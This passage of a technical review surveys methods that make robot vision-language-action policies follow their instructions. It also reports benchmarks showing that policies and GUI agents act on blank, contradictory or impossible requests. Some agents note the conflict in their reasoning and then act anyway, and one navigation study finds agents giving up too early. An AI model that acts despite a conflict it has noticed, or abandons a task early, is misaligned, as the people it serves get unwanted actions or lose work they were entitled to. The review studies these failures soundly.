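The number of possible tasks grows quickly. A table with six objects and three places to put them allows 18 simple tasks. At 150 demonstrations per task, as in LangGap, one table would need 2,700 demonstrations. If the robot should also do any two of the tasks in a given order, there are 306 more tasks.

The training data don't need to include every possible task in a scene to make the instruction necessary. A second equally common task lowers the best possible score without the instruction from 100% to 50%, while a tenth lowers it only from 11% to 10%. An operator's time is therefore better spent on a few tasks in each of many scenes than on every task in a few scenes, at least for preventing the policy from relying on the scene alone to choose a task. Teaching a policy to handle combinations it has never practised probably takes much more variety. π0.7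 did substantially worse on unfamiliar short tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their data with the most diverse tasks than when they removed a random 20%.

The tasks also have to be reasonably balanced. In Fang and colleagues' test, π0.5 kept reaching for the middle of three cups. Of its 22 demonstrations, 20 (91%) had that cup as the target, so ignoring the instruction would still have given the right movement in those 20.

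Generating data takes less work than collecting demonstrations, but CAST generates only movements, not images. The network is never trained on the view the robot would have had after turning off at the orange table. This may be one reason the robot coped badly with interruptions. On six instructions in the hallway it succeeded in 63% of trials, but when a person walked in front of it, success fell to 37% in the morning and 43% at night. The robot often avoided the person and then failed to return to its task. Slow computation could also be a reason, since the policy produced a new movement only four times a second. Glossop and colleagues expect generated images to help, provided they stay consistent with real ones and errors don't build up from frame to frame.

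## Giving the instruction more weight in training and at run time

Most existing robot recordings show only one task per scene, and collecting them again would be expensive. Several teams have therefore tried to make policies follow instructions better without new demonstrations. Some change the training objective, while others correct the trained policy's movements at run time without changing the policy itself. These methods make π0.5 reach for the requested object more often, but it still fails to complete most new requests.

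### Training with an image-only branch

Lian and colleagues had found that a policy trained without instructions did almost as well on some benchmarks as an ordinary one. Their remedy, LangForce, trains a policy in two branches that share one VLM. The VLM reads its tokens in order, and each token can attend only to those before it. The researchers add 64 new tokens, which they call *latent action queries*, and pass only these on to the action expert. The position of the queries in the sequence determines what they can contain:

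| Branch | Order of the tokens | What the queries can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only | Image, queries, instruction | The image |
| Full | Image, instruction, queries | The image and the instruction |

The action expert learns to predict the demonstrated movement from both sets of queries. Training normally sends a signal, the gradient, back through the whole network to adjust its parameters. In the image-only branch, the researchers stop the gradient of this movement prediction at the action expert so that it doesn't train the VLM to infer tasks from scenes. At run time, the robot uses only the full branch.

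Training also includes a log-likelihood ratio, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much more probable the movement becomes when the policy is given the instruction. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the scene and the movement than from the scene alone. In a kitchen with two equally common tasks, reaching for the stove's knob raises the probability of "turn on the stove" from 0.5 to 1, so the right side is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For a policy that ignores the instruction, the left side is always 0.

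LangForce rewards a large value of the right side. A network could raise that value by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image, which would make the second term smaller but damage the network's language ability. LangForce therefore stops the gradient through the second term as well, so that training treats it as a constant.

The term used in training differs from the one derived. No movement enters the image-only branch, so Lian and colleagues use the branch's queries in place of the movement a. But these queries draw only on the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction. With the second term fixed, training rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image and the queries. It isn't obvious why this should make a policy depend more on its instruction. Simply training the VLM to predict the instruction from the image raised success in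 SimplerEnv by less than two points.

The full method nevertheless raised average success there from 55.2% to 66.5% over four tasks, while adding only the queries raised it to 57.5%. Most of the full method's gain came from putting an eggplant in a basket (54.2% to 79.2%) and a carrot on a plate (50.0% to 63.8%). In RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm trained with four vegetables in the same scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 in 120 trials.

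These benchmarks count completed tasks, so some of the gain may come from better grasping. None of them includes a new task in a scene where the recordings showed only one task. In the closest test, the robot had practised with green, blue and yellow blocks and then had to pick up a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 2.

### Whether a new objective can replace new data

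If every recording in a kitchen shows the robot turning on the stove, p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) are both 1, so the log-likelihood ratio is always 0. A policy that would put the bowl on the plate if asked gets the same score as one that would turn on the stove whatever the instruction. Giving some recordings more weight can't separate the two policies, because both would turn on the stove in every recorded situation.

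A new objective can help more if a second task makes up 5% of the recordings. The ratio can then reach log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits for the rare task, but only 0.07 bits for the usual one. A better objective could extract more of the information in the rare recordings, which ordinary training may underuse. It could also help to preserve what the VLM learned about objects and words before it saw any robot data. Lian and colleagues similarly call collecting ambiguous scenes the long-term and fundamental solution, and offer LangForce as a way to make better use of existing recordings.

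The same limit applies to APT, the method of Xu and colleagues that first trains the action expert without language. They argue that the first stage learns what can be predicted from the image, so any further fall in the training loss has to come from the instruction. This works if the instruction can still lower the loss, but in a scene with only one task, the first stage can already reach the lowest possible loss.

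*LA4VLA* removes the image instead. It cuts existing demonstrations into 33,000 short pieces, pairs each with a description of the movement, and trains the network on the descriptions and movements alone, so the network has to use the words. This could teach the network that words matter for movement, but it can't teach it where the milk is, since that requires an image.

### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

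Image generators often use a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. The generator makes one prediction with the user's text and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Fang and colleagues apply the idea to robots in Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). If a_c is the movement that the policy predicts with the instruction and a_u the movement it predicts from the image alone, the robot carries out

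a = a_u + ω(a_c − a_u)

where ω sets the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 the formula returns the ordinary movement.

Suppose the usual object is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the requested one is 10 cm to the left. From the image alone, the policy would move the gripper 10 cm right. With the instruction, it would move 6 cm right, which is 4 cm closer to the requested object, but the arm would still go for the usual one. With rightward movement as positive, ω = 5 gives 10 + 5 × (6 − 10) = −10, so the gripper moves 10 cm left and reaches the requested object.

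| ω | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 cm right | Ordinary policy, heading for the usual object |
| 1.5 | 4 cm right | Still heading right, but less far |
| 5 | 10 cm left | Reaches the requested object |
| 8 | 22 cm left | Overshoots by 12 cm |

The best ω depends on how strongly the policy already responds to the instruction. If the policy would correctly move the arm 10 cm left without guidance, even ω = 1.5 would send it to 10 + 1.5 × (−10 − 10) = −20, which is 10 cm too far. If the policy ignores the instruction entirely, a_c equals a_u and ω has no effect. Guidance therefore helps most when the instruction affects the action, but too weakly.

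Fang and colleagues found that stronger guidance reduced the tendency to repeat the usual task but eventually made the robot's movements less accurate. They chose a guidance strength of 1.5 for most policies and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which responds least to instructions. In the example, a single correction at 1.5 doesn't bring the arm all the way to the requested object, but a real robot computes new movements every few steps, so small corrections can add up.

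The easier way to get the image-only prediction is to run the same policy again without the instruction. This requires no training, but the policy never learned to work without an instruction, so its prediction is only a rough estimate of the visual prior. The other way is to fine-tune a separate copy on the same recordings with all the instructions left out, which took about three hours on eight H100 graphics cards for LIBERO.

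Both helped on LIBERO-CF, where the instruction requests a new task in a familiar scene:

| Policy | Guidance | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Same policy, no instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Separate image-only copy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | None | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
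| π0 | Separate image-only copy | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate image-only copy | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

Guidance is much better at stopping the usual task than at producing the requested one. With the separate copy, π0.5's completion rate fell by 24.7 percentage points on the usual task but rose by only 8.5 points on the requested one. In most of the trials that account for the difference, the robot evidently completed neither task. This is clearest with OpenVLA-OFT, where guidance nearly halved completions of the usual task but the robot could still hardly do the requested one.

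A third option is to train one policy with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, as developers of image generators do. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, the share of CF-Spatial trials in which the policy touched the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. Leaving out instructions during fine-tuning apparently taught the policy to act without them.

*CogACT2* (2026) reports small gains from guidance in a model trained with language and images randomly dropped. At a guidance strength of 1.5, success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 61.8% to 63.2%. With training only in standard RoboTwin scenes, success in randomised ones rose from 70.7% to 74.0%. Each comparison switches guidance on and off in the same trained model, so it doesn't measure whether the dropout itself did harm. The gains nearly disappeared when the second prediction lacked the image as well as the instruction,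 as expected, because the difference between the two predictions then no longer isolates the effect of the instruction.

### Guidance on a real arm

Fang and colleagues also tried guidance with the separate image-only copy in their real scenes, where π0.5 had been trained mostly on one task. The guidance raised the share of trials in which the robot went for the right target by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and the success rate by 17.2 points.

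The gains from guidance varied a lot with the kind of request. In a scene where the robot had mostly practised picking up tape, it was asked for the mustard or the Pringles. It went for the right object in 14 of 20 trials without guidance and in all 20 with it, and its successes rose from 5 to 10. It improved much less with three identical cups. When asked for the left or right cup, it still went for the middle one in 12 of 20 trials, down from 15.

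In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations of four less-practised tasks. These are the successes in 40 trials, ten per task:

| Demonstrations of each task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

With one demonstration per task, adding guidance helped about as much as adding a second demonstration, and the two worked well together. With no demonstrations, the robot succeeded only at putting a cup on a plate. Even with guidance, it never picked up the left or right cup or put a cup in the basket. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill that the policy lacks.

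### Steering and attention recalibration

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a similar correction with training on reworded instructions, a method they call Residual Semantic Steering (RSS). A language model rewrites each instruction in many ways, and the policy learns to make the same movement for every version. At run time, the researchers multiply the difference between the predictions with and without the instruction, typically by 1.25 to 1.5.

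Their justification for steering assumes that the score for a movement is the sum of an image part and an instruction part. If so, steering multiplies only the instruction part. A request such as "pick up the left bowl" doesn't fit this assumption, because its effect on the movement depends on the image.

RSS raised π0's average success over nine versions of the LIBERO instructions from 52.4% to 82.2%, and π0.5's from 75.9% to 87.0%. These averages are a poor measure of instruction following, because doing the original task counts as success even when the instruction no longer names it. With a blank instruction, π0 did the original task 69.7% of the time, up from 25.2%, which means it was relying more on the scene.

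Steering can't easily explain that rise, because the two predictions should be nearly the same when the instruction is blank, which leaves almost no difference to exaggerate. The training must have made the policies better at acting without an instruction. Zhan and colleagues warn that their method may make a robot hesitate when it gets a vague command such as "do something", but π0.5 completed the usual task more often with that command, in 70.6% of trials, up from 46.9%.

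A more relevant test left two tasks out of the Goal recordings, then briefly trained π0.5 on those tasks. After ten training steps, success was 27% for the ordinary policy, 17% with steering alone and 31% with the full method. After 100 steps, it was 31% for both the ordinary policy and the full method. On this evidence, RSS seems to do little for new requests, although it later did well in independent tests.

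Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR) changes attention weights instead of movements. Zhang and colleagues, who also created ICBench, designed it to counter *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their relevance. IGAR identifies these tokens by their extreme internal values. In selected attention heads, it then cuts the weight of sink tokens in the instruction to 60% and redistributes the removed weight among the other instruction tokens.

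Suppose the image has an attention weight of 0.70, a sink token in the instruction has 0.20, and the other instruction tokens have 0.10 in total. IGAR moves 0.08 from the sink token to the other instruction tokens, which raises their total to 0.18 and leaves the image at 0.70. This step may make informative words count for more, but it doesn't correct the imbalance IGAR was supposed to correct, because no attention moves from the image to the instruction.

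Its effects differ widely between policies. In ICBench, where a lower success rate with a contradictory instruction counts as better, these are the results for false spatial relations in Goal:

| Policy | Before IGAR | After IGAR |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.4% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.2% | 58.4% |
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 96.2% |

Success with normal instructions changed by at most 1.5 points on average for any of the three. π0 had the largest drop in the table, but the researchers tested it with a different version of the method, one that compares predictions instead of moving attention. On a real arm, π0 with IGAR hovered or grasped at nothing when the instruction for placing a blue cube in a drawer contradicted the scene. The researchers count this as detecting the contradiction, but it could also be confusion.

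### When more weight on the words makes things worse

All the guidance methods so far are designed to increase the instruction's influence. In π0.5, the instruction draws the arm towards the named object through the image route, but towards the object's old position through the direct route. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, and they object that CAG amplifies both.

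Suppose the requested object has moved to the left and its old place is on the right. The image alone favours neither side. The instruction pushes the arm 1 cm left through the image route and 4 cm right through the direct route, a net 3 cm right. With ω = 3, CAG triples this to 9 cm, so the arm moves further from the object.

Something similar happened when a can of alphabet soup had swapped places with the butter. π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but in only 5 with CAG, when it mostly grasped the butter in the soup's old place. CAG helped the robot find the orange juice, however, so the net effect depends on which route is stronger for a given object.

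Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) corrects the two effects separately. At each step of flow matching, it computes two more predictions besides the network's usual push, v:

- one in which the main camera's image tokens can't attend to the names of objects in the instruction
- one in which the action tokens can't attend to the instruction at all.

Subtracting each of these from v gives the contribution of the blocked route. If v_g is the contribution of the image route and v_d that of the direct route, the corrected push is

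v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The researchers set a = 5 and b = 1, which strengthens the pull towards the object and removes the direct contribution completely. In the simplified example, this gives 3 + 5 × (−1) − 4 = −6, or 6 cm left, towards the object. PSG needs no training and no information about where the object is.

In LIBERO's Object scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in 22.0% of trials without PSG and 52.6% with it. Success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The robot reached the moved milk carton in none of 50 trials without PSG and in 46 of 50 with it. In 153 of 500 matched pairs of trials, the robot reached the right object only with PSG, and in no pair did it reach the object only without PSG.

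The researchers chose a and b partly on tasks that were also in the test, which could inflate the results. But in the 280 trials whose tasks and starting positions played no part in that choice, the policy still reached the object more often, with the rate rising from 18.2% to 42.5%. A smaller test of 200 trials showed that both corrections contribute. The ordinary policy reached the object 42 times. Strengthening only the image route raised this to 89, removing only the direct route raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105.

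PSG can only strengthen a connection between name and object that already exists. In π0, which has largely lost this connection, PSG raised the reaching rate from 0% to 1.2% and produced no successes. In the swapped scenes with π0.5, it made no difference for barbecue sauce, the object whose name doesn't draw the model's attention to the right part of the image.

### Comparing cost and benefit

The methods differ in what someone needs in order to use them:

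| Method | Extra training | Access to the policy | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Retraining with two branches | Weights and recordings | None from the second branch |
| CAG, same policy | None | Predicted movements only | 1.6 times the computing time |
| CAG, separate copy | Fine-tuning a second model | Weights and recordings | 1.7 times the time, 1.9 times the memory |
| RSS | Fine-tuning on reworded instructions | Weights and recordings | A second prediction |
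| IGAR | None | Internal activity and attention | Extra steps within the same prediction |
| PSG | None | Attention connections | About 1.5 times the time |

The simple version of CAG is the only one that could work with a closed model, provided the model's owner allows empty instructions. In tests by Fang and colleagues, it raised the time for each chunk from 80 to 127 milliseconds. The extra 47 milliseconds is a small delay when spread over a chunk of 15 steps.

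Zhang and colleagues compared several of the methods on the same tasks. "Reached" means that the gripper first closed on the requested object, or first touched it in tasks without grasping. The results for moved objects and new requests are averages over Object, Goal and Spatial scenes:

| Policy | Success on ordinary tasks | Moved objects: reached / completed | New requests: reached / completed |
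|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 62.6% / 31.7% | 44.6% / 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG, same policy | 87.7% | 61.1% / 29.6% | 47.7% / 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 76.5% / 44.7% | 50.4% / 34.3% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 78.7% / 46.1% | 58.8% / 37.1% |
| APT | 96.1% | 54.9% / 18.8% | 50.1% / 30.9% |

(For RSS and APT, the scores on ordinary tasks come from their developers.)

CAG lowered scores on ordinary tasks by nine points. Fang and colleagues report no such harm on their real robot arm, but there they used the separate image-only copy and ran only ten trials of each familiar task, too few to detect a loss of this size. Overshooting may explain the drop, since the ordinary policy already follows the instruction in nearly all of these tasks. Fang and colleagues suggest that future work could apply guidance only when the image and the instruction conflict, which might avoid the problem.

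RSS did best on moved objects and new requests, although the evidence from its developers' own tests is weak. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the reworded instructions and the steering, so either could explain the result.

On three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, PSG raised the reaching rate from 17.7% to 30.9%, about the same as CAG with a separate copy (30.7%). Success rose from 12.3% for π0.5 alone to 18.2% with PSG and 19.0% with CAG, so more than 80% of requests still failed with either method.

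Better guidance towards the object would solve only part of this. For objects in the Goal kitchen that had moved more than 30 cm, Zhang and colleagues replaced PSG's estimate with a push in exactly the right direction. The robot then reached the object in 81% of trials, compared with 50% for PSG, but completed only 18% of the tasks. In most of the trials where it reached the object, it couldn't complete the task from the new position.

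## Starting without an order and attempting impossible ones

Methods that give the instruction more weight can't help when the instruction is blank or asks for something the robot can't do, such as "eat the cream cheese". In both cases the robot should stay still or ask what the person wants, but current policies almost always start moving.

### Why the recordings never show a robot waiting

Demonstrations never pair a blank or impossible instruction with an arm at rest. They do include some pauses, such as when an operator hesitates, but developers often delete these. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains that policies trained on steps without movement learned to imitate them and sometimes froze for good. When the arm stays still, the next image looks the same, so the policy is likely to keep the arm still again.

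Keeping the still moments in the training data wouldn't teach a robot to wait for instructions either. Each comes from the middle of a task and is labeled with that task's instruction, so the network would learn to pause during a task, such as clearing a table. Ordinary imitation learning never includes a blank instruction, so the training data doesn't determine what the policy should do when it gets one.

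### Six policies and 200 starting positions

Jang and colleagues tested what happens in this case with six policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. They used the Goal kitchen and took 20 starting positions from the files for each of its ten tasks. Every policy ran once from each of these 200 positions with each instruction. The positions and the random seeds stayed the same, so that only the words differed. Each trial had one of four outcomes:

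- The robot completed one of the ten tasks.
- It touched something but completed nothing.
- It touched nothing, but its hand moved 5 cm or more.
- It touched nothing, and its hand stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

Only the last outcome counts as not starting, and it never occurred with a blank instruction in 1,200 trials. It never occurred with "do something" or "xxx" either. These are the shares of trials in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks, next to its normal success rate:

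| Policy | Success with the normal instruction | Any task: blank | Any task: "do something" | Any task: "xxx" | Most common task when blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on the cabinet |
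| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on the stove |

The standard success rate misses most of this because it counts only the task that the starting position came from. With a blank instruction, the researchers' version of GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of trials, but it completed the task matching the starting position in only 6.5%.

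SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it didn't stay still when it had no specific instruction. With a blank instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 trials. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 trials, but in those trials its arm still typically moved 42 cm from where it started.

The policies started from the same positions but defaulted to different tasks, so what a robot does without an order depends on its training as well as on the scene. A single run is also hard to predict. When only the random noise changed, each of the two versions of GR00T repeated its outcome from the same position in just 47% to 65% of cases.

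"Do something" is a debatable test of whether agents start without an order, since a person who says it is asking for some kind of action. The blank instruction and "xxx" contain no such request.

### Requests that no robot could carry out

The researchers also gave the two versions of GR00T six requests for actions the robot can't perform on objects in the kitchen, including "eat the cream cheese", "paint the cabinet red" and "throw the bowl at the wall". Neither version stayed still in any of 400 trials. The researchers' version instead completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% of its trials, and NVIDIA's did so in 73.0%. When the requests named things that weren't there, such as a banana or a television, the researchers' version completed a task in a similar 63.5% of trials.

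The same two versions nearly always switched to a different feasible task when asked, so the instruction determines which task the robot attempts, but not whether it acts. It may still affect how often the robot completes a task. NVIDIA's version completed one more often with an impossible request (73.0%) than with a blank one (43.5%), perhaps because a sentence that looks like a request makes it more likely to attempt a task it has learned. The researchers' version showed no such difference. Both versions share one architecture, and all the trials took place in one simulated kitchen.

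*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests eight policies on 1,413 faulty requests based on LIBERO tasks. Each request contradicts itself, names an absent object, assumes a false spatial relation, or is physically impossible. π0.5 completed the original task in 77.2% of trials with a faulty request, compared with 94.5% with a sound one. When the request contradicted itself, π0.5's success rate hardly changed (93.8% compared with 95.0%). OpenVLA's success rate fell much further, from 78.7% with sound requests to 22.5% across all faulty ones.

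OpenVLA's lower score may not reflect better judgement, because a robot can try the original task and fumble it. Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. To detect it, they compared each policy's movements in trials where it failed with the faulty request but succeeded from the same position with the sound one. In the failed trials, the hand still made on average 59% to 74% of its normal approach to the original object, depending on the policy. The commanded movements were only 13% to 37% smaller than normal, so the robots had mostly not stopped.

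The researchers also compared the path of the hand over the first 20 steps, using the score

similarity = exp(−D / 10 cm)

where D is the average distance between the two paths after matching them up. The policies averaged between 0.65 and 0.85 in the failed trials, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 2 to 4 cm. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because two arms that set off from the same point towards different objects may also be only a few centimetres apart after 20 steps.

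### A sentence, a gate and more training

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep a robot still when it has no task. The middle column gives the range over blank and meaningless instructions:

| Remedy | Stayed still without a task | Success with normal instructions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence, SmolVLA | 0% | 75.5% → 1.0% |
| Added sentence, the other five policies | 0% | 92.0–96.0% → 80.0–96.0% |
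| Gate, π0.5 | 66–100% | 96.0% → 73.5% |
| Gate, the other five policies | 96–100% | 75.5–96.0% → 67.5–97.0% |
| Fine-tuning, first run | 87.5–100% | 92.5% → 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning, second run | 1–57% | 92.5% → 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning, third run | 25–81% | 92.5% → 94.0% |

The simplest remedy was to put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This never kept any of the six policies still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than without it. The policies seem to have used the sentence as another cue for choosing a task. The researchers tried only one wording, but Hou and colleagues also had little success with a prompt to check whether the request made sense. With that prompt, π0-FAST's task completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points after faulty requests, but by 38.8 points after sound ones.

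The gate runs outside the policy. Before the robot moves, the policy computes one action chunk for the given instruction and another for a blank one, using the same image and the same noise. If the two chunks are nearly equal, the arm holds still for the whole trial. The researchers set the threshold above 95% of the differences they measured between chunks for the same instruction when only the noise changed. For their version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The chunk for "do something" typically differed from the blank one by 0.23, so the gate kept the arm still. The chunk for a normal instruction typically differed by 2.67, so the gate let the arm move.

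With π0.5, the gate blocked 22% of the normal instructions and let through 34% of the trials with "xxx". The blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including putting the bowl on the plate, which is the task π0.5 does most often without being asked. This weakness is inherent in the approach, because if a person requests what the robot would have done anyway, the words don't change the movement and the gate treats the request as empty. But an impossible request can pass if it changes the first movement enough.

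The gate can't check the robot later in a task either. In the researchers' version of GR00T, only 11.1% of the pairs of chunks for different instructions were within the threshold distance at the start of a task. By step 75, 94.6% were, so a gate applied then would block nearly everything.

The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T with 15% of the instructions replaced by blanks, neutral remarks or random letters, and with staying still as the correct response to them. Three training runs with different random seeds produced three policies. In 1,800 trials with blank or meaningless instructions, these policies never completed a task and almost never touched anything. But in two of the three, the arm often drifted. An average movement of only 0.17 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 300 steps.

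When the instruction named an absent object, none of the three policies ever stayed still. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, slightly more than without the extra training. The training had taught them to recognise text that doesn't look like a request. This is useful, but a text filter could probably do the same, and neither can detect that a requested object, such as a banana, is missing from the kitchen.

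### Blocking movement until a command arrives

A builder could avoid all this training by cutting power to the arm, or replacing its movements with a command to hold still, whenever no instruction has arrived. Jang and colleagues calculated that in their trials of π0.5, such an interlock would have prevented all 188 unrequested completions with a blank instruction. It would have let through "do something" and "xxx", which led to 180 and 173 completions in 200 trials each.

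The interlock checks only whether there is text, so it also passes overheard remarks and impossible requests. Sentences such as "the coffee is hot" led the researchers' version of GR00T to complete a task in at least 61% of trials. The interlock is a sensible precaution where an operator types and confirms every command, but other settings need a check on whether the command makes sense.

That could be a VLM that plans the robot's steps and passes them to the policy. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on 6,069 instructions that a planner should question or decline, each paired with a photograph of a scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash questioned or declined the most, at 39.0%, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's planner for robots, did so for only 16.5%. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% for instructions that named an object missing from the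 scene but 2.6% for those that fitted several objects equally well.

Unlike the policies, the planners responded strongly to a change in the prompt. When Yeke and colleagues told the models that they could decline instructions and when to do so, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's score rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Every instruction in this test was faulty, so a planner that declined everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show how many good instructions the planners would decline under the new prompt.

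*VLN-NF* (2026) asks navigation agents to find objects that don't exist, and reports that just adding a "not found" action can make an agent give up too early. An object may be behind a door, so an agent that hasn't looked there has no good reason to call the request impossible.

### Training a policy to reject requests

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, built the judgement into the policy. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), starts from LLARVA, a VLA that generates movements as tokens and can therefore also generate a reply in words. They trained it on simulated tasks with two kinds of false request added:

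- A plausible request names an object from another task, such as "close the blue safe" in a scene with a jar. The correct reply points out that there is no safe and asks whether the person meant the jar.
- An absurd request names something like an elephant. The correct reply is that there isn't one, and the interaction ends.

The researchers tested nine tasks with 25 episodes each. IVA caught all the plausible false requests, as well as all the absurd ones in seven tasks and 80% of them in the other two. LLARVA without this training caught none. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in detection as 97.56%, but the abstract in the publisher's online record gives it as 58.89%. The per-task results support the larger figure.

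LLARVA had never learned to reject anything, so its score of zero was expected. The results on normal requests are more informative. IVA succeeded in 42.7% of these trials and LLARVA in 38.7%, so learning to reject impossible requests did not measurably reduce IVA's performance on normal ones. Both success rates are low, and neither policy ever closed the jar.

IVA's training data include requests that look valid but require a refusal, which GR00T's fine-tuning data lacked. The word "safe" fits only one of the nine scenes, so the policy has to use the image to decide whether to refuse. But it may not have to look for a safe, because each task has its own familiar set of objects. A policy could recognise the scene with the jar and learn that safes don't belong there. Ruling this out would require removing the jar and then asking the robot to close it. Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA only in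 simulation, with short instructions similar in form to those in training.

### Impossible requests on a screen

Software agents that operate a phone or computer have an advantage over most VLAs, because their list of possible actions usually includes stopping and reporting a failure. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested whether they use it. Their benchmark, ConflictGUI, takes screenshots and instructions from three collections of Android tasks and alters the instructions in two ways:

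- An *instruction-internal conflict* is a request that contradicts itself, such as tapping "Delete" in order to save a file. The text alone reveals the problem.
- An *instruction–GUI context conflict* is a request that doesn't fit the screen, such as selecting an item under $500 when the only one costs $842.03.

The benchmark has 2,364 normal requests, 1,122 of the first kind of conflict and 1,174 of the second. The ten agents chose the right action for about 74% of the normal requests in the test set, but they stopped in only about 7% of the conflicts. In nearly three quarters of the conflicts, they took the same type of action as the original request called for. Telling the agents to check the request first helped some of them greatly and others hardly at all:

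| Agent | Method | Normal requests | Stopped: contradictory request | Stopped: request doesn't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt to check | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt to check | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt to check | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
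| Qwen3-VL-32B | ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | None | 74.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Prompt to check | 73.8% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | ConflictGuard | 71.4% | 44.2% | 66.6% |

None of these agents is among the strongest of late 2026, so current rates may be better. The marking is also strict, because an agent passes only if it stops, even when the only error in the request is an icon's colour.

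Huang and colleagues noticed that some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. Their remedy, ConflictGuard, therefore combines the prompt with a change to the model's internal activity:

1. For each kind of conflict, the researchers run the model on 300 pairs of a normal and an altered request. They record its internal state just before it writes an action, and find the main direction in which the states within a pair differ.
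2. They find another direction, v, that separates the states when the model writes a command to stop from those when it writes a click.
3. At run time, they measure how closely the current state h points in each conflict direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. If either cosine exceeds a threshold, they replace h with h + αv in a range of layers, which pushes the model towards stopping.

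For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the threshold is 0.10 and α is 6. A state with a cosine of 0.14 would trigger the push, but one with 0.05 would not. The threshold is needed because pushing on every request cut this model's success on normal requests from 70.8% to 46.2%.

ConflictGuard needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used with closed models such as GPT-5. It is also less reliable when the problem appears only after several steps, for example when the agent opens a page and the requested item isn't there. On 50 such tasks, the same Qwen model stopped correctly 2% of the time without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

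### Habit or overcompliance

An agent that attempts an impossible task may be acting from habit, doing what it usually does in that situation regardless of the request. It may also be overcompliant, trying to satisfy a request it should question. These can look the same when there is a request, but a blank instruction distinguishes them because an agent that still acts has no request to comply with.

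The evidence suggests that the robot policies fall back on habit. All six moved without an instruction, and five often completed a familiar task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to fetch salad dressing and still closed the gripper on the empty spot after researchers removed the dressing. When given impossible requests, GR00T completed ordinary kitchen tasks, sometimes more often than with a blank instruction, so the words may help trigger a habit. This still doesn't fit overcompliance well, because putting a bowl on a cabinet does nothing to satisfy a request to paint the cabinet red.

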